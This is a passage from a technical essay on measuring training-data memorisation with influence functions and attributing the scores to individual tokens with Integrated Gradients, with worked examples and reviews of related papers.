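$$M_{\text{remove}}(z) = -\nabla_\theta P(y|x;\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Down-weighting z hardly moves the parameters in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples constrain them there, but it moves them a long way in flat directions. An example that few others resemble tends to depend on flat directions, so it gets a high score.

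The loss L is −log P, so its gradient is −∇P/P, and the score can also be written as P × ∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L. This is never negative if R curves upwards in every direction.

The score is a rate per unit of weight, and removing one of n training examples takes away a weight of only 1/n. The most memorised negative review in SST-2 scored 14.83. Taken literally, this means that removing the review would lower the model's confidence in its label by 14.83/6,920, or about 0.002. That would be almost no memorisation on Feldman's scale from 0 to 1, so only the ranking of the scores is useful.

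### A derivative at full weight

The removal score has the same weakness as a gradient taken only at the input. It measures the slope at the example's full weight, and the slope there can be small even if removing the example would change the prediction a great deal.

Suppose a parameter θ affects only one of the n examples, with P = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and training adds a penalty of 0.0085θ²/n to the average loss to keep θ small. Training settles at θ ≈ 2.94, where P is about 0.95. Without the example, only the penalty remains, so θ returns to 0 and P falls to 0.5. The true effect of removing the example is therefore a drop in P of about 0.45.

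For the estimate, ∇P is 0.0475, ∇L is −0.05 and H is 0.0645/n. The score is 0.0475 × 0.05 × n/0.0645 = 0.037n, so the predicted fall is only 0.037.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose another example depends in the same way on a parameter of its own, with a penalty of 0.05θ²/n. The model's confidence in this label is only about 0.84, and removing the example lowers it by 0.34. The predicted fall is 0.095, so this example ranks above the earlier one, even though removal affects the earlier one more. Labels that a network has thoroughly memorised could therefore receive low scores if the network fits every training label almost perfectly.

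### What deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that R curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. R therefore has exactly one minimum, and H has an inverse. The derivation also assumes that training has reached this minimum.

Deep networks satisfy neither assumption. Their loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the loss is then flat or curves downwards in some directions, so H is singular or indefinite and the original formula is undefined.

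The usual remedy, damping, replaces H with H + λI, which adds λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, the inverse of a curvature of 1 falls only from 1 to 0.99. For a nearly flat direction with a curvature of 0.001, the inverse falls from 1,000 to 91. For a curvature of −0.004, it changes from −250, which has the wrong sign, to 167. Damping works only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative curvature.

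Damping is equivalent to a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² on moving away from the trained parameters. It mostly reduces movement in flat directions, which rare examples depend on, so it can shrink the differences that a memorisation score should detect.

Many implementations also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix:

$$G = \frac{J_1^\top C_1 J_1 + J_2^\top C_2 J_2 + \dots + J_n^\top C_n J_n}{n}$$

For the i-th training example, Jᵢ describes how the model's outputs change with its parameters, and Cᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. G has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual classification loss is. It can still have flat directions, so it needs damping too.

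### Approximating the inverse-Hessian product

With n training examples and p parameters, computing and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates that BERT's Hessian would take up about 12 petabytes. But the score requires only H⁻¹v for one vector v, and a program can multiply H by a vector without building H, using about as much computation as a gradient.

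Koh and Liang describe two ways to use this. The conjugate gradient method searches for the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is H⁻¹v. Each step goes through the whole training set. The stochastic method, known as LiSSA, instead samples one training example per step and repeats

$$u_j = v + (I - H_{\text{sample}})\,u_{j-1}$$

If v is 1 and the curvature is always 0.2, the values are 1, 1.8, 2.44, approaching the correct answer of 5. With a curvature of 0.001, the correct answer is 1,000, but the method reaches only about 63% of it after 1,000 steps. Stopping early therefore acts as extra damping. If the curvature is above 2, the values diverge, so users scale the loss down first.

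This is slow on a network with several layers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues needed about five minutes per test sentence for the top five layers of BERT on a 2015 graphics card, and the method became less stable with each layer they added.

Self-influence takes especially long to compute. A program can find which training examples influenced one prediction by computing H⁻¹∇P once and reusing it for every training example, but to score each example's influence on itself, it must compute a new product for each one. At five minutes each, 6,920 sentences would take 24 days. Zheng and Jiang reduced the computation by training only part of the network and using samples of the larger datasets.

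### Zheng and Jiang's scoring experiments

Zheng and Jiang used DistilBERT, which has six main layers. They froze the embeddings and the first four layers, and trained only the last two and the final classification layer. They applied it to three tasks:

- SST-2, where the model classifies review sentences as positive or negative
- SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 training pairs
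- Yahoo! Answers, where it sorts questions and answers into ten topics, with 10,000 training examples.

They first checked whether high-scoring examples are atypical. SST-2 has human labels for phrases as well as sentences, so the share of positive phrases in a review roughly measures how typical it is.

| Average share of positive phrases | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Most memorised 10% | 35.80% | 74.00% |
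| All | 23.24% | 86.39% |
| Least memorised 10% | 14.92% | 94.52% |

The differences are in the expected direction for both classes. The highest-scoring reviews often mix praise and criticism, while those that score zero tend to state their opinion bluntly. In SNLI, the highest-scoring example requires the model to treat a keyboard as a piano, and this pair of words occurs only twice in the training data. Another high-scoring example matches "iPod" with "mp3 player", a pair that occurs once.

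They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model five times, and compared its average accuracy with that after removing the same number of random examples. On SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. On a test set of 1,821 sentences, that is about 26 additional errors compared with 13. Removing high-scoring examples also lowered accuracy more than random removal on SNLI and Yahoo! Answers.

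This is evidence that the score finds useful examples, but a different measure of difficulty could pass the same test. Zheng and Jiang therefore repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy again fell further than with random removal, as Feldman and Zhang had found with their retraining-based scores. Zheng and Jiang treat this as verifying their score, but the experiment compares only the outcomes of removal, not the two scores for each image. Their image classifier was also a small network that used features from an already trained one. Little of the memorisation that Feldman and Zhang measured occurs in the last layer, so this set-up leaves out much of it.

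Three models trained on SST-2 with different random seeds produced nearly identical rankings, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The models started from the same pre-trained weights and had the same four layers frozen, so they probably differed less than models trained from scratch would. The agreement also doesn't show that the rankings match the effect of removing examples, because all three could contain the same error.

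One possible common error is to rank examples by how badly the model still fits them. Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared influence scores on SST-2 with scores that multiply the gradients of the training and test examples without using the Hessian. The rankings were very similar, and the same high-loss training examples tended to rank highest whatever the test sentence was. If this carries over to self-influence, the Hessian adds little and the score mainly reflects the size of the example's gradient.

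### Comparison with retraining

The influence function works well for simple models. Koh and Liang removed the 500 most influential images, one at a time, from the training set of a logistic regression model of handwritten digits, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the predicted ones. The theory assumes a strongly convex loss, which regularised logistic regression has.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) ran similar comparisons on neural networks. On a dataset of iris flowers, it used a network small enough that the Hessian could be computed exactly, but the influence estimates were still sometimes inaccurate. The rank correlation between predicted and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network was widened from 8 units to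 50.

Larger networks did worse. For the test image with the highest loss, ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, had a rank correlation of 0.22 on handwritten digits and 0.36 on CIFAR-10, even with weight decay. On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but retraining was an unreliable reference there. Training for two more passes over all the images changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images.

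In a small digit classifier, the estimates were much better for the most influential training images than for those at the 30th percentile of influence. This suggests that the top of a memorisation ranking is more reliable than the middle. The evidence is indirect because these experiments measured how training examples influence test examples rather than how they influence themselves.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes:

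- Retraining from scratch can lead to a different minimum from the one near the trained parameters.
- Damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
- If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The program only approximates the inverse-Hessian product.

The first three causes dominated in all their neural networks. They mean that the influence function answers a different question, which Bae and colleagues write as

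$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Here θˢ are the trained parameters, which need not be optimal, and Dᵢ measures how far the prediction for example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. The solution, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes what happens if the loss on z is allowed to rise while the model's other predictions and its parameters stay close to their trained values.

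Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from the training set of each of several digit classifiers. The table gives the rank correlations between the predicted changes in test loss and three possible references.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
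| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Most random examples have very little influence, so the near-zero correlations with retraining may be partly due to noise. But for every network, the agreement with the PBRF is far better than with retraining.

For self-influence, the PBRF measures how much confidence the model can lose in one label without changing its other predictions much. A high value means the model treats the example as a special case. This is a reasonable meaning of memorisation, and it fits the mixed reviews and rare word pairs that Zheng and Jiang found. It differs from Feldman's meaning because the model has already been trained on the example and keeps most of what it learned from it.

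*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes another reference that starts from the finished model. It compares the results of training the model further with and without one example, averaged over random orders of the data. The paper's derivation of the influence function does not assume convexity or that the model has reached an optimum. Influence functions approximated the effect of further training consistently but not very well. Simple products of gradients approximated it better at first but got worse as training continued.

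Copies of an example in the training data lower its self-influence, just as they lower Feldman's score. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports an average self-influence of 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates.

### Large language models

Model size alone no longer rules out computing influence functions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the damped Gauss-Newton version to models of up to 52 billion parameters and interprets the results through the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

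In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got poor results from influence functions in most of their tests on Llama-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In one test they fine-tuned each model on 20 harmful examples mixed with over 200 harmless ones, then used each method to identify the training example that had most influenced a harmful answer. For Llama-2, the two methods that approximate the Hessian picked a harmful example in 0.3% and 7.3% of cases, while comparing the model's internal representations of the examples did so in 97.7%.

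They blame errors in the inverse-Hessian product and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. They also blame the definition itself, because a large change in parameters may not change the model's behaviour much. However, their test assumes that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the answer, and they did not check this by retraining. Representational similarity cannot replace a memorisation score either, because every example is perfectly similar to itself.

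### Raising the score on purpose

Some proposals for data markets would pay sellers more for examples with high memorisation scores. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, showed that sellers could inflate their scores. Their best attack treats an image as a matrix of numbers, replaces it with its pseudoinverse (the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that may not have one), and rescales the result to valid pixel values, leaving the label unchanged. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model or the scoring method.

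They estimated Feldman's score with 100 models per run. For the image classifier VGG-11, altering ten images of handwritten digits raised their average score by 0.62, where ordinary images averaged 0.01. On CIFAR-10 the increase was 0.43, against an ordinary average of 0.23. Altering 1,000 images produced smaller increases of 0.20 and 0.09 respectively. The attack also raised three proxies for memorisation that take less computation, while tiny changes designed to flip the model's prediction hardly affected those proxies.

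The scores for the altered images are correct, because the definition measures whether a model needs an example in its training set to learn the label, and for these images it does. A highly memorised example is not necessarily valuable, though. Do and colleagues did not attack an influence-function score, but Koh and Liang had already noted that outliers with a high loss can dominate influence, so the removal score probably offers little protection.

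### Better estimators

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASTRA, a method for calculating the inverse Hessian-vector product in the influence function. ASTRA speeds up an iterative series like LiSSA's by using EKFAC, an approximation of the curvature that takes little compute. It needs fewer iterations than the plain series, is more accurate than EKFAC alone, and can significantly improve attribution. But it leaves the influence formula unchanged, so the gap between the PBRF and retraining remains.

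MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian and its assumptions. Training is a long sequence of updates, and each update depends on the weights of the examples in it. MAGIC applies the chain rule backwards through all the updates to compute the exact derivative of a final prediction with respect to every example's weight. The training procedure must be smooth, meaning that small changes in these weights have predictable effects, so some standard procedures need to be modified first.

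Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's loss predictions by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same starting values and data order. On CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

This is by far the best result for tracing a prediction to its training data, but it helps less with memorisation. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one prediction. Only one of those numbers is a self-influence, so scoring all n examples takes n passes, each needing about as much compute as a training run. Retraining without each example in turn, with the random seed fixed, takes about the same compute. MAGIC still measures a slope at full weight, so its accuracy on test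 examples doesn't guarantee accuracy for a memorised example's own label, where removing the example can have a much larger effect.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes with two methods, MAGE and SPELL. They measure combinations of many predictions in each pass and reconstruct the separate influences from these measurements. Both beat the alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. The reconstruction relies on patterns that predictions share, so it may lose influence specific to a single example, and the tests did not measure self-influence separately.

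For a model the size of DistilBERT, retraining on random subsets is now a realistic alternative. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* used 100 models, each trained on 80% of the data, and *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) also used a modest number of subset models. If 80 of 100 models are trained on an example, the standard error of its Feldman score is at most about 0.125. That is small enough to distinguish a score of 0.65 from one of 0.03, but too large to rank examples with similar scores. With 4,000 models, each trained on 70% of the data, the standard error is below 0.02.

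The cheapest option is to average the example's loss over the T passes of a single training run. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes this as an efficient proxy for the memorisation score:

$$\text{CSL}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i, W_t)\big)$$

Wₜ stands for the model's parameters after pass t. An example with losses of 2.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.05 has an average loss of 0.91, while an easy example with losses of 0.3, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 averages 0.095. The model fits both labels well by the end of training, so a gradient taken then might not separate the two examples, but the average loss does. The average is misleading for an example that the model never learns, because its average loss is high although its memorisation score is close to zero.

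Subset retraining is therefore the best way to rank a few thousand examples. The average loss works as a first screen, and MAGIC is suited to a handful of individual cases. But retraining produces only one number per example. The influence function depends on the example's embeddings through ∇L, and Zheng and Jiang chose it because they could divide the result among the tokens.

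## Dividing the memorisation score among tokens

Integrated Gradients divides up a difference between two points, but the removal score is a value at a single point. Removing a review from the training set reduces its weight to zero but doesn't turn it into another text, so a path has no second table of embeddings to start from. Instead of removing the review, Zheng and Jiang therefore kept its label and replaced its text with a baseline of the same length in which every token is [MASK].

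### The replacement score

Koh and Liang had already worked out what happens to a model when one training example takes the place of another. Let z = (x, y) be the original example and z′ = (x′, y) its baseline version. The exchange moves a small weight ε from z to z′, so the new optimum is

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z',-z} = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z',\theta) - \epsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

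The derivation follows that of the removal score, with one more gradient. At the new optimum, HΔ + ε∇L(z′) − ε∇L(z) is approximately zero, so the parameters shift by

$$\Delta \approx \epsilon\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)\big)$$

Multiplying by ∇P gives the change in the model's confidence in the label. Dividing by ε and reversing the sign gives the replacement score:

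$$M_{\text{replace}}(z) = -s^\top\big(\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)\big), \qquad s = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta P(y|x;\hat\theta)$$

The vector s has one number for each parameter. The removal score is −sᵀ∇L(z), so the two scores differ by a single term:

$$M_{\text{replace}}(z) = M_{\text{remove}}(z) + s^\top\nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)$$

They agree only if this term is zero, which means that a little more weight on the masked text would leave the confidence unchanged.

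The text can change completely, because ε interpolates between the two examples and only the weight has to change by a small amount. Koh and Liang point out that this makes the formula useful for discrete data such as text, although they had not tried it on such data.

### The token formula

The replacement score is a difference between two values of one function. Let X be the table of embeddings for the training text, with N rows and d columns, and let

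$$\varphi(X) = -s^\top \nabla_\theta L\big((X,y),\hat\theta\big)$$

With s, the label and the trained parameters held constant, M_replace is φ(X) − φ(X′). Memorisation attribution is ordinary Integrated Gradients with φ in place of the model's output. The score of token t is

$$a_t = \sum_{l=1}^{d} (X_{t,l} - X'_{t,l}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \varphi\big(X' + \alpha(X - X')\big)}{\partial X_{t,l}}\, d\alpha$$

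Zheng and Jiang reach the same formula by a slightly different route. They write g(X) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and express g(X) − g(X′) as the integral of g's derivative along the straight line. They then multiply by s:

$$r = \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(X' + \alpha(X-X')\big)}{\partial X}\,d\alpha\right]^\top s$$

This gives one number for each entry of the embedding table. The score of token t is minus the sum, along row t, of each number times its entry's difference from the baseline. The two versions are equal because s is constant, so multiplying by it before or after integrating gives the same result.

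### A two-word example

Suppose a classifier recognises only two words and has no bias term:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \text{sigmoid}(2x_1 - x_2)$$

The first word is positive and the second is negative. A training review labelled "negative" contains both words, so the input is (1, 1). The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7311 and the correct label 0.2689. The baseline is (0, 0), and the Hessian is the identity matrix to keep the arithmetic short.

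The gradient of the loss for each weight is p times the value of its word, and the gradient of the confidence is −p(1 − p) times that value. At (1, 1), both entries of s are therefore −0.1966. This gives

$$\varphi(x_1,x_2) = 0.1966 \times p(x_1,x_2) \times (x_1 + x_2)$$

At the input, φ is 0.1966 × 0.7311 × 2 = 0.287. At the baseline it is 0, so the replacement score is 0.287. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both words have the value α and p is sigmoid(α). The derivatives are

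$$\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_1} = 0.1966\,\big[p + 4\alpha p(1-p)\big], \qquad \frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial x_2} = 0.1966\,\big[p - 2\alpha p(1-p)\big]$$

Over the path, p averages 0.620 and αp(1 − p) averages 0.111. The positive word therefore scores 0.1966 × (0.620 + 0.444) = 0.209, and the negative word scores 0.1966 × (0.620 − 0.222) = 0.078. The two scores add up to the full 0.287.

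Each score has two parts. The first, 0.122 for both words, arises because a review affects a word's weight only if it contains the word. The second depends on how the word changes the model's error. The positive word makes the label "negative" harder to predict, which enlarges the gradient for both weights and adds 0.087 to the word's score. The negative word makes the label easier to predict, which lowers its score by 0.044.

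For the same review, ordinary Integrated Gradients instead gives scores of −0.462 for the positive word and 0.231 for the negative one. The confidence in "negative" falls from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.269 at the input. The positive word, which counts most against the label, has the largest share of the memorisation, and the negative word, which supports the label, also has a positive share.

Multiplying the gradient at the input by the input itself gives 0.298 and 0.066, which add up to 0.365 before rounding, 27% more than the score. This is in effect the local measure that *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* considers for input tokens, which rescales the embedding by 1 + ε. Zheng and Jiang chose the integral because a gradient can flatten out near the input.

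### One review in two roles

The replacement score uses the review twice, as the training example whose weight changes and as the example on which the formula measures the model's confidence. Only the training copy changes along the path. The vector s is computed from the complete review and stays the same at every step. The token scores therefore measure how much the model's confidence in the full review's label depends on each word having been in the training copy.

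Recomputing s at every step would let both copies change. In the two-word example, the shares would then be about 0.14 for the positive word and 0.15 for the negative one, which reverses their order. The total would still be 0.287, because both versions of the calculation give zero at the baseline, so comparing it with the replacement score would not reveal the mistake.

Bacha and George show how much an influence map depends on the test image that is held fixed. They computed maps for a single training photograph of a person and a dog. The most influential region was the person when the test image was labelled "person" and the dog when it was labelled "dog". They used a different influence score, based on the angle between two gradients, but they also held the test image fixed while differentiating with respect to the training image.

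### The algorithm and its cost

For one training example, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of P with respect to the parameters, using the complete text.
2. Solve for s = H⁻¹∇P with one of the iterative methods for inverse-Hessian products, and store it as a constant.
3. Build the baseline table X′ with the same number of rows, and keep the label y.
4. At each of 50 evenly spaced points from X′ to X, run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Keep the record of operations, so that the program can differentiate this gradient again.
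5. Multiply the gradient by −s and add up the products, which gives the single number φ. Differentiate φ with respect to the embeddings at that point.
6. Average the 50 results, multiply by X − X′, and sum over the dimensions of each token.
7. Compare the total with −sᵀ(∇L(z) − ∇L(z′)), which takes only two ordinary gradients.

The order in step 5 saves a great deal of memory. The last two layers of DistilBERT have about 14 million parameters, and a sentence of 20 tokens has 20 × 768 = 15,360 embedding numbers. The full matrix of derivatives would have over 200 billion entries and take up nearly 900 gigabytes. Multiplying by s first reduces the parameter gradient to one number, so the second differentiation returns only 15,360 derivatives, one for each embedding number. Koh and Liang use the same method, which takes about as long as computing a few ordinary gradients.

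Each of the 50 points requires a forward pass, a backward pass to the parameters, and a second backward pass through both. This is more work per point than attributing a prediction, but step 2 usually takes far longer than the whole path. On a digit classifier, Koh and Liang's sampling method used ten runs of 5,000 Hessian-vector products to compute one vector s. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential examples, and even that run used a hundred times as many products as there are points on the path.

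If the removal score has already been calculated as −sᵀ∇L(z), s can be reused, and the token attributions add only the 50 double-backward passes. A single script in Zheng and Jiang's published code computes both the scores and the attributions. Only the examples at the top of the ranking need token attributions.

Freezing most of the network makes s shorter, but computing gradients with respect to the input still requires backpropagating through every layer. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of an image network and still had to differentiate through the whole network to get gradients for the pixels. Zheng and Jiang's vector s covers the last two layers of DistilBERT and its classification layer, but the second backward pass in step 5 goes through all six layers to the embeddings.

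Freezing the embeddings also avoids a problem with the path. If training adjusted the embedding table, each word's row would be among the parameters, and its gradient would depend on whether the word was in the text. A point halfway between "promise" and [MASK] has no row of its own, so g(X) would be undefined there without a rule for dividing the gradient between the two rows.

In the two-word example, 50 steps give scores of 0.211 and 0.078, whose sum is about 0.6% too high. A language model is much less regular, and the integrand here is a second derivative, so 50 steps may be too few even where they are enough to attribute a prediction. The comparison in step 7 detects this kind of error, but it cannot detect an error in s, because the same s appears on both sides. If the inverse Hessian is poorly approximated, the token scores can therefore add up to the expected total even though that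 total is wrong.

### Which axioms carry over

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) set a precedent by applying Integrated Gradients to its own scores instead of a prediction, to measure how pairs of features interact, and then checking each axiom for the new quantity. The same check for memorisation shows that every axiom holds for φ, provided that φ is regular enough for the integral to recover its change, but the axioms guarantee less about the model from which φ comes.

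| Axiom | What holds for φ | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The token scores add up to the replacement score. | They need not add up to the removal score or to the effect of retraining. |
| Sensitivity (a) | If only one token differs from the baseline and φ changes, that token has a non-zero score. | A token that changes the prediction can still score zero. |
| Sensitivity (b) | A token that never affects φ scores zero. | A token that never affects the prediction can have a non-zero score. |
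| Implementation invariance | Two programs that compute the same φ give the same scores. | Two networks with the same outputs can have different φ. |
| Linearity | The contributions of different layers' parameters add up. | The scores for an average of two models are not the average of their scores. |
| Symmetry preservation | Tokens that are interchangeable in φ, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, have equal scores. | Tokens that are interchangeable in the prediction can have different scores. |

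The example can test sensitivity (b) if the second word's weight is changed from −1 to 0. The word then has no effect on any prediction, but it still receives 0.075 of a total score of 0.185. This is reasonable because the weight is zero only as a result of training, and training without this review might have given it another value.

Symmetry can also fail for a good reason. Suppose both words have a weight of 1, so they affect the prediction equally, and the label is still "negative". Suppose also that the first word is common in the training data and the second is rare, so the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The common word then scores 0.017 and the rare one 0.085, because the other examples constrain the common word's weight more, so this review has less effect on it. A memorisation score should reflect that difference, but plain Integrated Gradients on the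 prediction would give the two words equal scores.

The failure of implementation invariance is harder to defend. For Janizek and colleagues, the axiom carried over directly because their quantity depends only on the model's outputs and their derivatives with respect to the input. φ also depends on how the parameters produce those outputs. In the original two-word model, the term 2x₁ can be written as v × 2x₁, where v is a trained parameter equal to 1. This leaves every prediction unchanged, but with the Hessian still set to the identity, the score rises from 0.287 to 0.719. The two words' shares become 0.706 and 0.013, so the positive word accounts for 98% of the total, up from 73%.

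The exact Hessian would undo this, since the curvature for v is four times the curvature for the original weight. The damped Hessian undoes it only partly, because damping adds the same λ to the curvature for every parameter, whatever its scale. A real network's token scores therefore depend somewhat on the damping and on how the parameters are scaled, even when its outputs do not.

However, full invariance would be the wrong requirement. If two networks give the same output for every input but one has extra parameters that training could have used, removing a training example may affect them differently, in which case their memorisation also differs.

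The token scores have the known weaknesses of Integrated Gradients as well as its axioms. Because the method is complete and linear in φ, the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies, so a positive token score does not guarantee that strengthening the token would raise φ. Lundstrom and colleagues show that a feature's score changes with the input at a rate of at most M + |a − b|L/2, where M is the steepest slope of the function in that feature, |a − b| is the feature's range, and L limits how fast the gradient changes. φ is already built from a gradient, so it satisfies this limit on the gradient only if the network is smoother than an ordinary prediction would require. The bound also leaves out the change in s when the review changes.

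### Jumps in ReLU networks

Completeness can fail outright in a ReLU network. Take a unit with one input and a bias b:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x + b), \qquad b = -1$$

The gradient of f with respect to b is 0 when x is below 1 and 1 when x is above 1, so it rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2. But its derivative with respect to x is zero everywhere except at x = 1, where it jumps, so the integral is 0, and adding steps does not change that. If s is −1, φ rises by 1, but Integrated Gradients attributes none of this rise to x, the only input.

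A jump in the gradient can also make the integral miss part of the total change. If the unit computes ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = -1, the gradient for w is 0 below x = 1 and equal to x above it. The gradient rises from 0 to 2 as x increases to 2, but the integral recovers only the increase of 1 between x = 1 and x = 2, and misses the jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1.

Ordinary Integrated Gradients does not have this problem, because the output of a ReLU network is continuous and only its slope jumps. Memorisation attribution integrates the derivative of a function that already depends on those slopes, so the function itself can jump. The original completeness result in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires the function to be continuous everywhere, and the stricter condition of Lerma and Lucas also excludes jumps. Bacha and George set ReLU kinks aside because they have measure zero,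 which means a randomly chosen point almost never falls on one. This ensures that a gradient exists at almost every training image, but not that the attributions integrated along a path sum to the difference in the function between its endpoints.

Only ReLUs that lie between a trained parameter and the output can cause the jumps. For images, Zheng and Jiang trained a small network on features from a frozen ResNet50, so ResNet50's many ReLUs cause no jumps, though any ReLU inside the small network could. DistilBERT's own layers use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. But the ready-made DistilBERT classifier in the transformers library adds a ReLU just before its final layer, so users of that classifier need to check the total.

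GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. If GELU replaces ReLU in the one-unit example, the gradient for b rises continuously from −0.08 to 1.08, and the integral recovers the whole change of 1.17. However, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that GELU and similar functions also have nearly flat regions, where the gradients along an entire path can be tiny. The scores then add up correctly but are all close to zero and therefore uninformative.

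For a trained ReLU network, one can swap in a smooth function just for the attribution. Janizek and colleagues faced a related problem, since the second derivatives they needed are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They replaced ReLU with SoftPlus, without retraining:

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right)$$

A larger β brings SoftPlus closer to ReLU. Each jump becomes a steep but continuous rise, and the integral divides it among the tokens in proportion to how much each one changes the unit's input along the path. Step 2 must also use the smoothed network, because s depends on the same gradients.

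Koh and Liang tested a similar fix on the influence function. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s with the hinge loss, which has a sharp bend like ReLU's. The influence estimates considerably overstated the effect of removing an image. They then kept the trained weights and smoothed the hinge loss only for the influence calculation, which gave a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation was still 0.91 when the smoothed loss was a hundred times less sharp.

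Janizek and colleagues proved their bound for a one-layer network, where the number of steps their method may need grows with β². The one-unit example shows why a very large β is a bad choice. With β = 10, the sum is 1.00 with either 50 or 51 steps. With β = 1,000, the sum is 10 with 50 steps, because one point lands exactly on the bend, and practically 0 with 51 steps, because every point misses it.

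Repeating step 7 with more integration steps helps distinguish the two kinds of error. If the gap keeps shrinking, the original run used too few steps. If it levels off well above zero, the path probably crosses a jump, and the network needs smoothing before the token scores can add up.

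## What the masked baseline does to the memorisation score

For a prediction, an uninformative baseline is an input at which the model's output is close to zero. A memorisation baseline replaces the original example in the training set, so it needs to be uninformative as a training example. Zheng and Jiang describe it as an instance that "does not have any influence on any test instance". They assume, without testing it, that their masked sequence meets this condition even though it keeps the original label. They also rank training examples by the removal score but divide the replacement score among the tokens, and they don't report how much the two scores differ.

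### The gap between the two scores

The removal score equals the replacement score plus φ(X′), the influence of the masked example on the model's confidence in the full review's label. The completeness check cannot detect this difference because it compares the token scores only with the replacement score.

For a classifier with two classes, the gap splits into factors. Let m(x) be the logit of the correct label minus the other logit. Let P be the model's probability for the label given the full text, and P′ its probability for the same label given the masked text. By the chain rule, ∇P is P(1 − P)∇m(x) and the loss gradient of the masked example is −(1 − P′)∇m(x′), so

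$$\text{gap} = P(1-P)\,(1-P')\;\nabla m(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla m(x')$$

The factor 1 − P′ is the model's error on the masked text. The last factor measures how far the two texts depend on the same parameters. Putting x in place of x′ gives the removal score, so the share of the score that no token receives is

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{M_{\text{remove}}} = \frac{1-P'}{1-P} \times \frac{\nabla m(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla m(x')}{\nabla m(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla m(x)}$$

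The first fraction is a ratio of errors, and the second can be called the overlap.

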